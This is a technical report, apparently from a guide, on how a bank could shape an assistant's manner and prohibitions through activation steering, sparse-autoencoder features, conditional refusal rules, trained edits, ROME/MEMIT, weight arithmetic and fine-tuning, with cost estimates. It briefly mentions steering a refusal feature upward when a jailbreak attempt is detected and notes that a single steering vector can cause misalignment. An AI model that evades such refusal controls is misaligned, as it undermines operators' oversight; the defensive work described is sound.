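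#### Doing without the SAE

The bank can also skip the dictionary and subtract one average activation from the other:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average over examples that show the trait and μ₋ the average over examples that do not. The result is a single direction that the bank can add to the activations at a chosen strength. Computing it takes little data. For each behaviour, Bas and Novak used five prompts that elicited it and five that did not, each combined with 20 questions.

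This vector contains everything that differs between the two groups. If the formal examples are also longer, adding the vector will also lengthen the answers. An engineer with an SAE might notice a feature for long answers and delete it, but a difference of means is a list of thousands of unlabelled numbers. It can, however, capture parts of a trait for which the SAE has no feature.

A large gap between the two averages does not mean the vector will work. Across the 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found practically no correlation (−0.05) between the size of the gap and the strength of the trait in the steered answers, so the bank has to test each vector by generating text.

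### Rules that apply only sometimes

Formality should apply to every answer, but the rule against investment advice should act only on requests for advice. Otherwise the assistant would refuse to discuss overdrafts. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, developed a method for this at IBM Research. It uses a behaviour vector v, which pushes the model towards refusing, and a condition vector c, which goes with a type of request:

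x′ = x + g·α·v, where g = 1 if sim(x, proj_c x) > θ, and g = 0 otherwise

The term proj_c x is the part of the activation x that lies along c. The similarity, sim, is the cosine of the angle between that part and the whole activation. It is 0 if the activation is perpendicular to c and 1 if the activation lies entirely along c. The switch g turns the steering on when the similarity passes the threshold θ.

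Lee and colleagues derived c from examples on and off the topic. A program then searched for the layer and threshold that best separated the two groups, and for whether the similarity should be above or below that threshold. In one model, the best rule was to refuse when the similarity at layer 7 fell below 0.048.

Engineers can join such conditions with "or", for instance to refuse both hate speech and requests for legal opinions. They can also reverse a condition, so the model refuses everything except health questions. The reversed conditions also worked on subjects missing from the training examples, including financial advice. A bank could use a reversed condition to keep its assistant on banking.

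The rule on investment advice is harder because the bank wants to treat questions about the same subject differently, such as "What is an index fund?" and "Should I buy an index fund?" Its examples for the condition would have to include many investment questions of both kinds. Reversed conditions worked better for a subject that was very different from the others, such as hate speech, than for legal opinions. Lee and colleagues tested whole subjects, so their results do not show whether a condition vector can separate questions within one subject.

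*C-ΔΘ* (2026), which used the method as a baseline, notes that the published implementation checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt. If a customer asks for an explanation and the model goes on to recommend something in its answer, the rule will not take effect.

Goodfire's rules used SAE features in place of condition vectors. Engineers could compare a feature with a number or another feature, and combine comparisons with "and" and "or". When the condition was met, the rule either changed other features or stopped the answer. The example in the documentation makes a model talk like a pirate when a feature for whales exceeds 0.75. More usefully, Goodfire increased a refusal feature when it detected an attempt to trick the model into breaking its rules. Features that steer poorly may still work as conditions, because a condition only has to detect something.

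In 2024, Goodfire suggested a customer service agent that offers bigger discounts when the model detects an angry customer. This is easy to write as a rule, though a bank might not want to reward customers for being angry.

A more elaborate method, DSPA, selects features based on the prompt. Sawant and Krejčí describe how it uses an SAE to analyse the prompt in the model's early layers and then activates suitable features in later ones. They consider it more effective than a fixed list of features, which can add signals irrelevant to the conversation.

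### A sample profile for the bank

The following profile, including its feature names and numbers, is invented for illustration. Each strength is the value the feature is clamped to, as a fraction of its largest observed activation.

| Trait and wanted level | Feature | Strength | Condition | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise: most answers between 40 and 120 words | "brief, direct answers" | 0.3 | Always | Count the words in 200 answers; check that warnings about fees are still there |
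| Formal: 60 out of 100 on the bank's own scale | "formal business writing" | 0.4 | Always | The average score of 100 answers is between 55 and 65 |
| Formal (continued) | "casual chat" | 0 | Always | Same as above |
| Open about uncertainty | "admitting limits of knowledge" | 0.5 | "question about the future" above 0.2 | The model expresses doubt about at least 45 of 50 forecasts and at most 5 of 50 settled facts |
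| No investment advice | "politely declining" | 0.8 | "investments" and "request for a recommendation" both above 0.3 | The model declines at least 98 of 100 requests for a tip and answers at least 98 of 100 requests for an explanation |

The software needs only the feature, strength and condition. The trait and the test are for people, and they are the parts the bank can keep when it changes models.

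The file must also name the model, the layer and the SAE. Qwen-Scope has a separate SAE for every layer of every model it covers, so feature 6159 at one layer is unrelated to feature 6159 at the next.

Each row involves an unstated judgement. For example, a feature for questions about the future would not activate when a customer asks about a fee that the bank's documents do not mention, although the assistant should admit uncertainty then too. The last row depends on the SAE having a feature for requests for a recommendation, not just for questions in general. If it has none, the engineers could train a condition vector on their own examples or put the rule in the prompt.

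### Requirements that translate poorly

#### Knowledge and expertise

The profile cannot include new knowledge, such as the bank's mortgage rate. Steering can also fail to bring out knowledge the model already has. When Bas and Novak steered their Llama model to imitate public figures such as Marie Curie, it scored 51.4 out of 100, compared with 89.1 when a prompt told it whom to imitate. For personality traits, steering scored slightly higher than prompting, at 90.8 to 87.9.

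Occupations can cause the same problem. Steering the model to be a doctor was among the cases that fell 40 to 60 points short of prompting. A requirement such as "answer like an experienced mortgage adviser" combines a manner with knowledge, so the bank would do better to separate the two and use features only for the manner.

#### Procedures

A clamped feature pushes in the same direction at every token and doesn't track which steps are complete. By itself, it can't put steps in order, such as asking which account a customer has, then checking the fee, then explaining how to avoid it. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) comes closest to a feature for a procedure. It identifies features associated with particular reasoning strategies and steers with them. Such a feature may make a strategy more likely, but it doesn't order the steps. A programmer could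 switch features on and off as the conversation advances, but the procedure would then be in the program rather than the profile.

#### Exact prohibitions

In the best result that Lee and colleagues list, conditional steering raised a Qwen model's refusals of harmful requests from 45.8% to 90.7%, and its refusals of harmless ones from zero to 2.2%. If the bank's rule performed equally well, it would fail to stop 93 of every 1,000 customers who asked for a stock tip. Performance can also vary with the wording of the requests. The refusal feature in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* worked less well on the WildGuard test prompts than on the other sets.

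A prompt cannot guarantee a prohibition either. If the bank must never name a particular fund, it should have ordinary software search each answer for the name before the customer sees it. The same applies to exact formatting rules. Bas and Novak could steer their model to use double spacing, but steering it to write in capital letters often worked less well than prompting it to.

#### Traits spread over many features

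A profile is easy to read when each trait has one or two entries, but not when a trait has 25, as openness did. Even with that many features, human judges reliably recognised the change in openness in only 30% of trials, compared with 98% for conscientiousness.

The manner of a typical AI assistant also seems to be spread across several features and layers. Danilov and colleagues found features that bring it out at all three layers they examined. Some make the model step out of a role and comment on how it would play it. Others leave the role intact but add an assistant's habits, such as repeatedly offering to help. A company's "brand voice" is probably just as spread out, so the company will have to break it down into narrower traits or settle for a difference of means that nobody can interpret.

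### Is a profile more precise than a prompt?

In 2024, Goodfire argued for feature steering partly on the grounds that it is more precise than prompting. It said a prompt can only ask for concise answers or not, while a feature can be set to any value. The company published a chart of average answer length at different strengths of a conciseness feature. It also gave the hypothetical example of a firm with ten groups of customers, each wanting a different level of detail. The firm could adjust a few features for each group instead of maintaining ten prompts, or might let customers set the levels themselves with sliders.

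Goodfire's argument is weak for conciseness, because the bank can write "no more than 80 words" in a prompt. The model may overshoot, but the prompt sets the limit in words, the unit the bank cares about, and a feature strength doesn't. The bank also doesn't need ten separate prompts for ten groups, since it can keep one prompt and change a sentence for each group. The argument is stronger for traits that have no natural unit, such as formality. "Fairly formal" doesn't specify how formal, whereas a calibrated feature strength can bring the average close to a chosen score, though individual answers may still vary.

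A feature profile specifies the intervention precisely, so two engineers who apply the same file to the same model will make the same change to a given activation. However, an entry such as "politely declining, 0.8" does not define what counts as advice. In a prompt, the bank can state that the assistant may explain how a fund works and compare published fees, but may not say whether the customer should buy. It can also add an exception for customers who already have an adviser. A list of features and strengths does not express these distinctions as directly.

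A prompt does not determine how firmly the model will follow it. Lee and colleagues argue that prompting offers only weak control, and when they restricted models to one subject, conditional steering worked better than a prompt in most categories. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, though, and newer ones may follow such an instruction better.

Goodfire expected developers to still write a careful system prompt and to add features where the prompt fell short. The bank would define investment advice in the prompt and use features for matters of degree, such as how formal the model should be when declining to give that advice.

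## How is an edit applied, at run time or in the weights?

The bank's engineers can apply a profile of features and strengths by running extra software that alters the model's activations as it generates text, or by changing the model's weights and deploying it like any other model. For the simplest kind of edit, both methods produce exactly the same model.

### A fixed vector

The simplest edit adds one vector to the residual stream at every token:

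h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation for one token at the chosen layer, v is the direction and α is the strength. The layer's last step in computing h is to multiply a list of inputs m by a weight matrix W and add a fixed list of numbers b, called the bias. It adds the result to r, the vector that the residual stream already held:

h = r + Wm + b

With steering, this becomes:

h′ = r + Wm + (b + αv)

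The engineers can therefore discard the steering software and replace the bias b with b + αv. If b is (0.1, 0, −0.2), v is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and α is 2.5, the new bias is (1.6, 2, −0.2). *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes steering as a change to the bias. Llama models have no bias in this part of the network, so the engineers would have to add one. To undo the edit, they subtract αv, which requires a record of that vector but no copy of the old model.

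An early method of this kind worked on attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) shifted the outputs of selected heads to make a 7-billion-parameter Llama model more truthful, and needed as few as 40 examples to find the heads and directions. A head's output passes through a fixed matrix before it joins the residual stream, so a constant shift to that output adds a constant to the stream. If the shift applies at every token, it too can become a bias.

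The equivalence fails if the software steers only some tokens. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) add vectors only at the latest token of each step, and a small network chooses which layers to steer for each question. A bias cannot do either, because it acts on every token of every text.

### Edits that depend on the text

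A clamp cannot become a bias, because it raises a feature on some tokens and lowers it on others, and no single vector does both. A conditional rule cannot become a bias either, because it pushes on some texts and leaves others alone. In IBM's conditional steering, the push is either on or off. *GAPS* (2026) also describes a method with a gradual gate, a number between 0 and 1 from a classifier, so the push grows with the strength of the behaviour it is meant to suppress.

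Some edits that depend on the text can still go into the weights. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, multiply single numbers in the activations instead of adding a vector. A weight matrix W turns its input x into a sum of its columns, each weighted by one number from the input:

Wx = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Raising x₂ by 30% has the same effect on this sum as raising every number in column W₂ by 30%. Changing the matrix can therefore produce this edit, even though the size of its effect varies with the text, in proportion to x₂. Rules with thresholds, such as "only if the similarity exceeds 0.3", cannot be written into a matrix. These rules, which include clamps on SAE features, need software that runs alongside the model or extra components inside it.

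Feng and colleagues choose which numbers to scale without any training, by comparing pairs of good and bad answers and counting how often each number is higher for the good one. In one attention head of a Llama 2 model, scaling a single number raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 70.5% to 74.5%, while the better of two methods that steered the whole head reached 73.7%. That number was the best of about 32 they tried in the head, so the comparison is biased in its favor. But scaling other numbers in the same head lowered accuracy, which is good evidence that steering a whole head mixes useful changes with harmful ones.

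### Trained edits

The directions described so far come from comparing activations or from an SAE. A training program can also find them from a set of examples. As in fine-tuning, it adjusts numbers until the edited model gives the answers in the examples, but it changes only the numbers that define the edit and keeps the model's own weights fixed.

#### One trained vector

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, introduced a method called ReFT-r1, which trains one vector w to detect a concept and to produce it. For each token, the program measures how far the activation lies along w and counts negative values as zero. It averages the k largest values in the text to get a strength s, then steers every token:

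h′ = h + s·w

Training makes the example answers more probable and penalises detections weaker than the top k, so that w responds to few tokens. Wu and colleagues used 144 examples per concept, half of which showed the concept. A language model wrote the positive examples for a fraction of a cent each. After training, the engineers drop the detection step and add w at a strength they choose, so the finished edit is a fixed vector and can become a bias term.

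Choosing that strength takes work. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for every concept and had a language model score the results. Bao, Li and colleagues (*Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, 2026) instead train the strength and the direction together. Because the edit is the product of the two, training can become unstable if both change quickly and can stall if both change slowly. Their analysis shows that one must change more slowly when the other changes faster. Engineers have to find suitable settings once for each layer but can then reuse them for every new vector.

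Bao and colleagues also steer only a few tokens of the prompt, because steering every token can make the answer worse. Steering a few still affects the answer, because the model stores information about each prompt token and uses it through attention as it generates text.

#### LoReFT

*ReFT* (2024) introduced a more flexible edit called LoReFT. It grew out of an interpretability experiment in which researchers copy part of an activation from one text into the processing of another, to test what that part represents. LoReFT replaces the copied values with values it computes:

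h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The matrix R defines a small number of directions, and Rh is the activation's current position along them. The target position is Wh + b, where W and b are learned in training and belong to the edit, not the model. The formula replaces the current position with the target and leaves everything at right angles to those directions unchanged. If R has one direction and W is zero, the target is always b, so the edit clamps the activation to a fixed value along that direction. Training W as well lets the target vary with the text.

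The training program learns R, W and b. In one experiment, training a LoReFT edit for Llama 2 on 1,000 examples of instructions and answers took 18 minutes on one graphics processor, and the resulting edit was about a megabyte. LoReFT acts on a fixed number of tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt, and the paper suggests that the edit's influence fades as the answer gets longer. This may be why LoReFT did worse than LoRA on arithmetic problems with long written solutions.

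#### Imitating a prompt

A system prompt also changes activations, so an edit can learn from the changes a prompt makes. *Steer Like the LLM* compared a model's activations with and without an instruction to be sycophantic. The instruction changed them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas a fixed vector pushes equally everywhere. The paper's method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), therefore trains a gate along with the direction z:

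h′ = h + α·λ(h)·z, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + c)

The training has four steps:

1. The model answers a set of questions with the instruction in its prompt.
2. A second language model scores the answers, and the software discards any that are incoherent or fail to show the trait.
3. The model processes each remaining answer twice, once with the instruction and once with the edit in its place.
4. The training program adjusts w, c and z to shrink the difference between the two sets of activations.

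Edits for personality traits started from up to 1,000 answers with the trait and 1,000 with its opposite, though the answers with the trait were enough on their own. *AxBench* started from 72 examples per concept, written by a stronger model.

For the bank, PSR would turn a paragraph about formality into a small component with an adjustable strength. The bank still has to write the paragraph, and the method needs at least some answers in which the prompt worked. Some instructions also cannot be reduced to one direction per layer. For several formatting rules in the tests, training barely brought the activations closer to those of the prompted model. An instruction such as "include two sections" also contains a number that can change, and a single edit has no way to specify it.

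A lighter variant uses a precomputed direction and trains only the gate. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) does this at every layer, so engineers don't have to choose a layer or a strength by hand.

### A vector from a written request

Every trained edit described so far needs its own examples and training run. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) describes a second network trained to produce the vectors. An engineer types a request such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", and the network returns a vector to add to the main model's residual stream.

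The second network starts as a copy of the main model with some of its later layers removed. Sun and colleagues trained it on about 16,000 requests, each paired with 72 ordinary prompts. For each pair, the network produced a vector, the main model answered with that vector added, and training adjusted the network to make the desired answer more likely. Performance on new requests improved roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training requests, so each further gain requires many more requests.

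The simplest version takes only the request as input and returns the same vector for every customer, so the bank could save that vector as a bias. The best version also uses the main model's activations for the customer's question to adjust the vector, so the second network has to keep running.

A bank could describe a new trait and try it within seconds, but someone must first train the second network for the bank's model. The published version covers two Gemma 2 models. Its training requests came from SAE feature labels, and Sun and colleagues call the limited range of these requests a key weakness. A request such as "decline to recommend investments but explain how they work" is more complicated than most such labels.

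### Rewriting a fact with ROME and MEMIT

ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, changes the model's weights. It treats one matrix in a multilayer perceptron as a memory that returns a value for a given key. When the model processes "Berlin Philharmonic", the key k is the list of numbers entering the matrix W at the last token of the name, and the value Wk is what the matrix adds to the residual stream. Later layers use the value to complete sentences about the orchestra.

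Suppose engineers want the model to name Kirill Petrenko as the orchestra's principal conductor instead of Simon Rattle. ROME proceeds as follows:

1. It picks a layer, using an experiment that traces where the fact seems to be stored. (Whether such experiments find the best place to edit is a separate question.)
2. It runs the model on several texts containing the orchestra's name and averages the keys to get k*.
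3. It searches for a new value v* that makes the model answer "Kirill Petrenko". This step uses gradient training, but only on the one vector. A penalty discourages values that change what the model takes the orchestra to be.
4. It computes a new matrix Ŵ that returns v* for k* and disturbs other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact formula:

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)uᵀ / (uᵀk*), where u = C⁻¹k*

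The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and multiplying by its inverse turns u away from directions that many other keys share. For the orchestra's own key, uᵀk* cancels and Ŵk* = v*, as intended. For any other key k, the result is:

Ŵk = Wk + s(v* − Wk*), where s = uᵀk / uᵀk*

The number s is the share of the change that reaches the other key. If u and k* are both (1, 0) and another orchestra's key is (0.1, 0.9), then s is 0.1, and a tenth of Petrenko's value is added to the other orchestra's value. The change to W is a rank-one update, meaning a column of numbers times a row of numbers.

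*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2023), by the same group, extended the method to many facts at once. MEMIT puts the new keys side by side in a matrix K and the wanted values in V, then computes:

Ŵ = W + (V − WK)Kᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is a weighted version of C, and the weight sets how strongly the method protects existing memories. The formula minimises the total error over old and new facts, so it may not store any single fact exactly. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, the paper that introduced MEMIT, reports success rates close to 100% for 10,000 facts inserted into a 6-billion-parameter model.

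#### What later tests found

Those success rates depended on how researchers tested the edits. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested a range of editing methods on ordinary question answering. After a single edit, the methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports. The main reason was a practice called teacher forcing. The older tests gave the model help it wouldn't get from a customer. They supplied the correct answer up to each word, checked only whether the model predicted the next one, and stopped at the length of the correct answer. A model that would have started with the wrong word, or named Petrenko and then carried on to Rattle, could still pass.

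The same study also found that the methods it tested failed drastically after 1,000 successive edits. Based on the formula for s, one possible reason is that every edit slightly changes the outputs for other keys, and these changes add up. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traced some early collapses to a simpler cause. The original code used the averaged key in some parts of the formula and a single text's key in others, so the terms no longer cancelled. The change to the matrix then became enormous when the denominator was close to zero.

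Newer methods better preserve a model's general ability over many edits. Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, found that repeated edits made the edited matrix grow in magnitude until it dominated the model's output. By limiting that growth and stopping the search for v* earlier, they made 10,000 edits in sequence without loss of general ability. Preserving general ability does not establish that the new facts appear in free text, which is a stricter test.

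Neither method suits the bank's profile, because both need a subject whose key they can look up, and formality has none.

### Adding and subtracting weights

Behaviour can also have a direction in the weights. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model and subtracted the original weights from the new ones to get what they called a task vector. Adding this vector to the original model produces the fine-tuned behaviour, and subtracting it reduces that behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on toxic comments and then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss of fluency.

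A task vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed, wanted or not. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, reduce this problem by fine-tuning two copies of the model, one on examples of a behaviour and one on examples of its opposite:

θ′ = θ + λ(θ₊ − θ₋)

θ stands for all the weights of the original model, θ₊ and θ₋ for those of the two copies, and λ for the strength. The bank would train one copy on formal answers and the other on casual answers to the same questions. Both copies would learn that customers ask about banking, and subtracting one copy's weights from the other's would largely remove that shared learning. But the subtraction, like a difference of average activations, would keep anything else that accompanies formality in the examples.

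This method only loosely fits the definition of editing, because it can be used without examining the model's internals. The SAE-based method PISCES fits better.

### Where editing meets fine-tuning

The table compares the methods, with LoRA for reference. A change depends on the input if its effect on the activations varies with the text.

| Method | What the engineers store | Depends on the input? | How they undo it | Gradient training? |
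|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | One vector and a strength | No | Stop adding it, or subtract it from the bias | No, apart from the SAE if they use one |
| Clamped feature or conditional rule | The feature or condition, with its values | Yes | Switch off the rule | No, apart from the SAE |
| ReFT-r1 | One vector and a strength | No, once trained | As for a fixed vector | Yes |
| LoReFT | Two small matrices and a short list of numbers for each edit | Yes | Detach them | Yes |
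| PSR | A direction and a gate for each edited layer | Yes | Detach them | Yes |
| HyperSteer | A second network | In the best version | Switch it off | Yes, once for all requests |
| ROME and MEMIT | Changed matrices | Yes, through the key | Restore the old matrices | Only to find each new value |
| Weight arithmetic | A difference between two sets of weights | Yes | Subtract it | Yes, in the fine-tuning runs |
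| LoRA | Two small matrices for each adapted matrix | Yes | Detach or subtract them | Yes |

LoRA resembles steering. In its smallest form, it adds the product of a column b and a row aᵀ to a weight matrix. For an input x, this adds b(aᵀx) to the matrix's output, which is the fixed direction b with a strength that depends on the input. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image models, therefore describes this form of LoRA as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. The methods differ in size. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and outputs, a steering vector has 4,096 numbers, a LoRA of rank 8 has 65,536, and retraining the whole matrix changes almost 17 million.

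Training a small number of parameters can match full fine-tuning. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per layer by reinforcement learning, rewarding a model for each correct answer to a school mathematics problem. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that already followed instructions went from 66% to 87% correct, the same result as full fine-tuning. The version without instruction training went from 1% to 70%, compared with 74% for LoRA and 76% for full fine-tuning. Because these vectors are biases learned through training, the method could just as accurately be called fine-tuning.

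*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, and found that edits learned through training usually balanced effect and side effects better than edits computed without it. The strongest methods are therefore the ones most like fine-tuning. Editing and fine-tuning differ in degree, according to how many numbers the training may change and how easily engineers can inspect or remove the result.

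A trained edit has some of the same problems as fine-tuning, including that it can learn accidental patterns in the examples. A fixed vector has less room to store such patterns than a full set of weights, but even a single vector can cause misalignment. The bank should therefore check the examples for a trained edit as carefully as it would for fine-tuning.

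## What does each route cost, and which can a company use today?

For a weight matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, full fine-tuning can change 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers, LoRA of rank 16 trains 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072, and a steering vector has 4,096. At two bytes per number, the full matrix takes up about 34 megabytes, the LoRA matrices 262 kilobytes and the steering vector 8 kilobytes.

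These ratios are a poor guide to cost. LoRA training still has to run every example through the whole model, then work backwards through it to calculate how to change each trained number, so it saves more memory than computation. Computation is also a small part of the bill. The bank has to pay people to write examples or find features, test the result, and repeat much of this work when the base model changes. It also pays for every answer the model gives.

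### Fine-tuning

Vendors charge for training by the token, counting each token once per pass through the data. As of late November 2026, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists $10 per million tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, $6.72 for Llama 3.3 70B and $0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list lists $25 for GPT-4.1 and $5 for GPT-4.1 mini, though only for existing customers.

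If the bank has 4,000 conversations of 500 tokens each and trains on them twice, it pays for 4 million tokens. That costs $40 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, $100 with GPT-4.1 and less than $3 with the small Llama model. Preparing the conversations costs far more, because an employee who spends three minutes writing or correcting each one needs 200 hours.

A fine-tuned model can also cost more to run. OpenAI charges $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, twice the price listed for the ordinary version in OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 mini*. Google charges the same for tuned and ordinary models in its "global" region. In its other regions, tuned versions of three Gemini models cost 1.5 times as much as the ordinary versions, which matters to a bank that must keep its data in one country. Together AI, which trains and hosts open-weight models, charges by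 the minute for the dedicated server that runs a tuned model.

### Prompting

A prompt needs no training, but the model has to process it with every question. If the bank's instructions take up 600 tokens and customers ask a million questions a year, that adds 600 million tokens a year. Google will charge $1.50 per million tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash from January 2027, and at that price the instructions would cost $900 a year.

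Caching can reduce this cost further. The vendor stores the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuses them when the next request starts the same way. Google charges $0.15 per million cached tokens for the same model, so the instructions would cost about $90 if every request used the cache. Shorter prompts, which Google lists as a benefit of fine-tuning, save little at these prices.

### Editing

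Feature steering requires an SAE. The Qwen team has published free SAEs for its own models. For another model of 8 billion parameters, the bank could train its own. An SAE with 64,000 features, for a running vector of 4,096 numbers, would have about 524 million weights in its encoder and decoder.

Training an SAE at the model's middle layer would cost roughly $125, assuming 4 billion tokens of training text and an Nvidia H100 processor rented at $4 an hour. Running a network takes about two operations per weight for each token, and training takes about six, so running the model's first half needs 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations and training the SAE needs 1.3 × 10¹⁹. An H100 doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would finish in about 31 hours. Together AI has advertised an H100 at $3.36 an hour, and Morph's *Together AI Pricing* (2026), a page from another vendor, lists $3.99 for July 2026.

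For a small model and one layer, computation is not the obstacle, though the bank would probably need several runs and somebody has to label the features. Anthropic expected that a dictionary covering most of what a large commercial model represents would take more computation than training the model had.

Testing candidate features is cheap for the same reason. If the engineers try 12 features at 14 strengths on 50 questions each, they get 8,400 answers. A grading model that reads 500 tokens per answer would read 4.2 million tokens. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, at $2 per million tokens, this costs $8.40 plus a little for generating the scores. The engineers' time costs more, because they have to read enough of the answers to notice anything the grading model's instructions don't cover.

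#### Slower answers

Adding a fixed vector takes 4,096 additions per token, which is negligible next to the roughly 16 billion operations an 8-billion-parameter model already does. Engineers can eliminate even that extra arithmetic by storing the vector as a bias in the model. Clamping a feature takes more computation. The Qwen SAEs keep only the largest feature values, so the software has to compute all 64,000 to find them. The encoder that does this has 262 million weights, and running it adds about 3% to the model's arithmetic for each layer the bank edits.

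The delay could be longer in practice, because the software has to intervene in the middle of the model's computation. Programs that serve models to many people get much of their speed by processing requests together. A run-time edit has to work within that process and, if profiles differ, apply the right strengths for each customer. Lee and colleagues published code for conditional steering, but the bank would have to test whether research code can keep up with its traffic. Edits stored in the weights are easier to serve if the serving program accepts the changed model. For Llama models, for example, the program would have to support a bias that the original lacks.

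### A year's budget for the bank

The following budget compares the three routes over one year. The vendor prices are real, except that the H100 price is rounded to $4 an hour. The hours are assumptions:

- Staff time costs $80 an hour.
- Customers ask a million questions. Each brings 1,500 tokens of conversation and retrieved documents, and each answer has 150 tokens.
- Prompting and fine-tuning use Gemini 3.8 Flash at its 2027 price, without caching. Fine-tuning takes three training runs and removes the need for the 600-token prompt.
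- Editing uses an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with a free SAE, on one H100 that runs all year.
- The bank moves to a new base model once. It can reuse its examples, but it has to find the features again.

| Cost | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the prompt, writing examples or finding features | 20 hours: $1,600 | 200 hours: $16,000 | 80 hours: $6,400 |
| Technical set-up and training | None | 20 hours and $120: $1,720 | 40 hours: $3,200 |
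| Testing | 40 hours: $3,200 | 40 hours: $3,200 | 40 hours: $3,200 |
| Answering customers | $4,275 | $3,375 | $35,040 |
| Moving to a new model | 50 hours: $4,000 | 60 hours and $120: $4,920 | 120 hours: $9,600 |
| **Total** | **$13,075** | **$29,215** | **$57,440** |

The server accounts for more than half the cost of editing, and it has to run even when no one is asking questions. The smaller Qwen model would probably also give worse answers than Gemini. If the bank already runs an open-weight model on its own server, it pays for the server under every route. The other costs then come to about $9,000 for prompting, $22,000 for editing and $26,000 for fine-tuning.

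Whether editing or fine-tuning is cheaper depends on the assumed hours. If a language model drafts the examples and employees need only one minute to check each, the cost of fine-tuning falls to about $15,000, less than editing. A bank that already has thousands of good conversations on file would save even more. Prompting stays cheapest under all these assumptions, because it needs no examples, training or search for features.

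A very large company could still save money by fine-tuning. Leaving out the 600-token prompt saves $900 per million questions, so fine-tuning would recover its extra $17,000 after about 19 million questions, or about 190 million if the prompt is cached. High volume also favours dedicated servers. At 10 million questions a year, Gemini with a prompt would cost about $43,000 to run. A single H100 would cost less, if it could handle that many questions.

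### Which models can customers still fine-tune?

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in steps. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July, it also stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will no longer be able to train models from 6 January 2027, but they can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models.

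GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the only models with training prices on the current list, shut down on 14 January 2027. A model trained on the last permitted day will normally work for about a week, although OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown. An earlier copy of OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer asked whether the money spent on training GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted.

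OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for both GPT-4.1 models. It costs $0.10 per million input tokens, an eighth of the price of a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini. A customer who fine-tuned the older model mainly to avoid paying for a larger one may have little reason to fine-tune again.

Microsoft sells some of the same models and is giving its customers more time to train and use fine-tuned versions. As of June 2026, it planned to run fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models until 14 October 2027 and to let existing customers train them until at least April 2027. For new customers, training was due to end when the base model retired in October 2026. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), a Microsoft blog post, mentions hundreds of customers with fine-tuned versions of those two models.

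Google still accepts new training jobs, though not for its latest models. Its price list covers Gemini 3.8 Flash and several older Gemini models, but no version of Gemini 4. Such gaps can make it hard for a customer to replace a fine-tuned model. *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a question on Google's developer forum, came from a customer who had a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in production and planned to move to Gemini 3 before a shutdown scheduled for June 2026. No Gemini 3 model could be fine-tuned at that time.

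Amazon's cloud service offers even less choice for fine-tuning other companies' closed models, whose weights are not released. As of July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's own Nova models, several Llama models and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024.

#### Open-weight models

Customers who want to fine-tune a recent, capable model increasingly have to choose an open-weight one. Google's list of models for fine-tuning includes Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The startup Thinking Machines trains much larger ones through its Tinker service. By the time Tinker opened to everyone in December 2025, it had added the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

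These services require the bank to upload its examples, which could be a problem if the examples come from real customers. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a guide for university researchers, recommends training on local machines when the data is sensitive, even though setup takes more work. The guide warns that Stanford has not approved Together AI or Tinker for its data.

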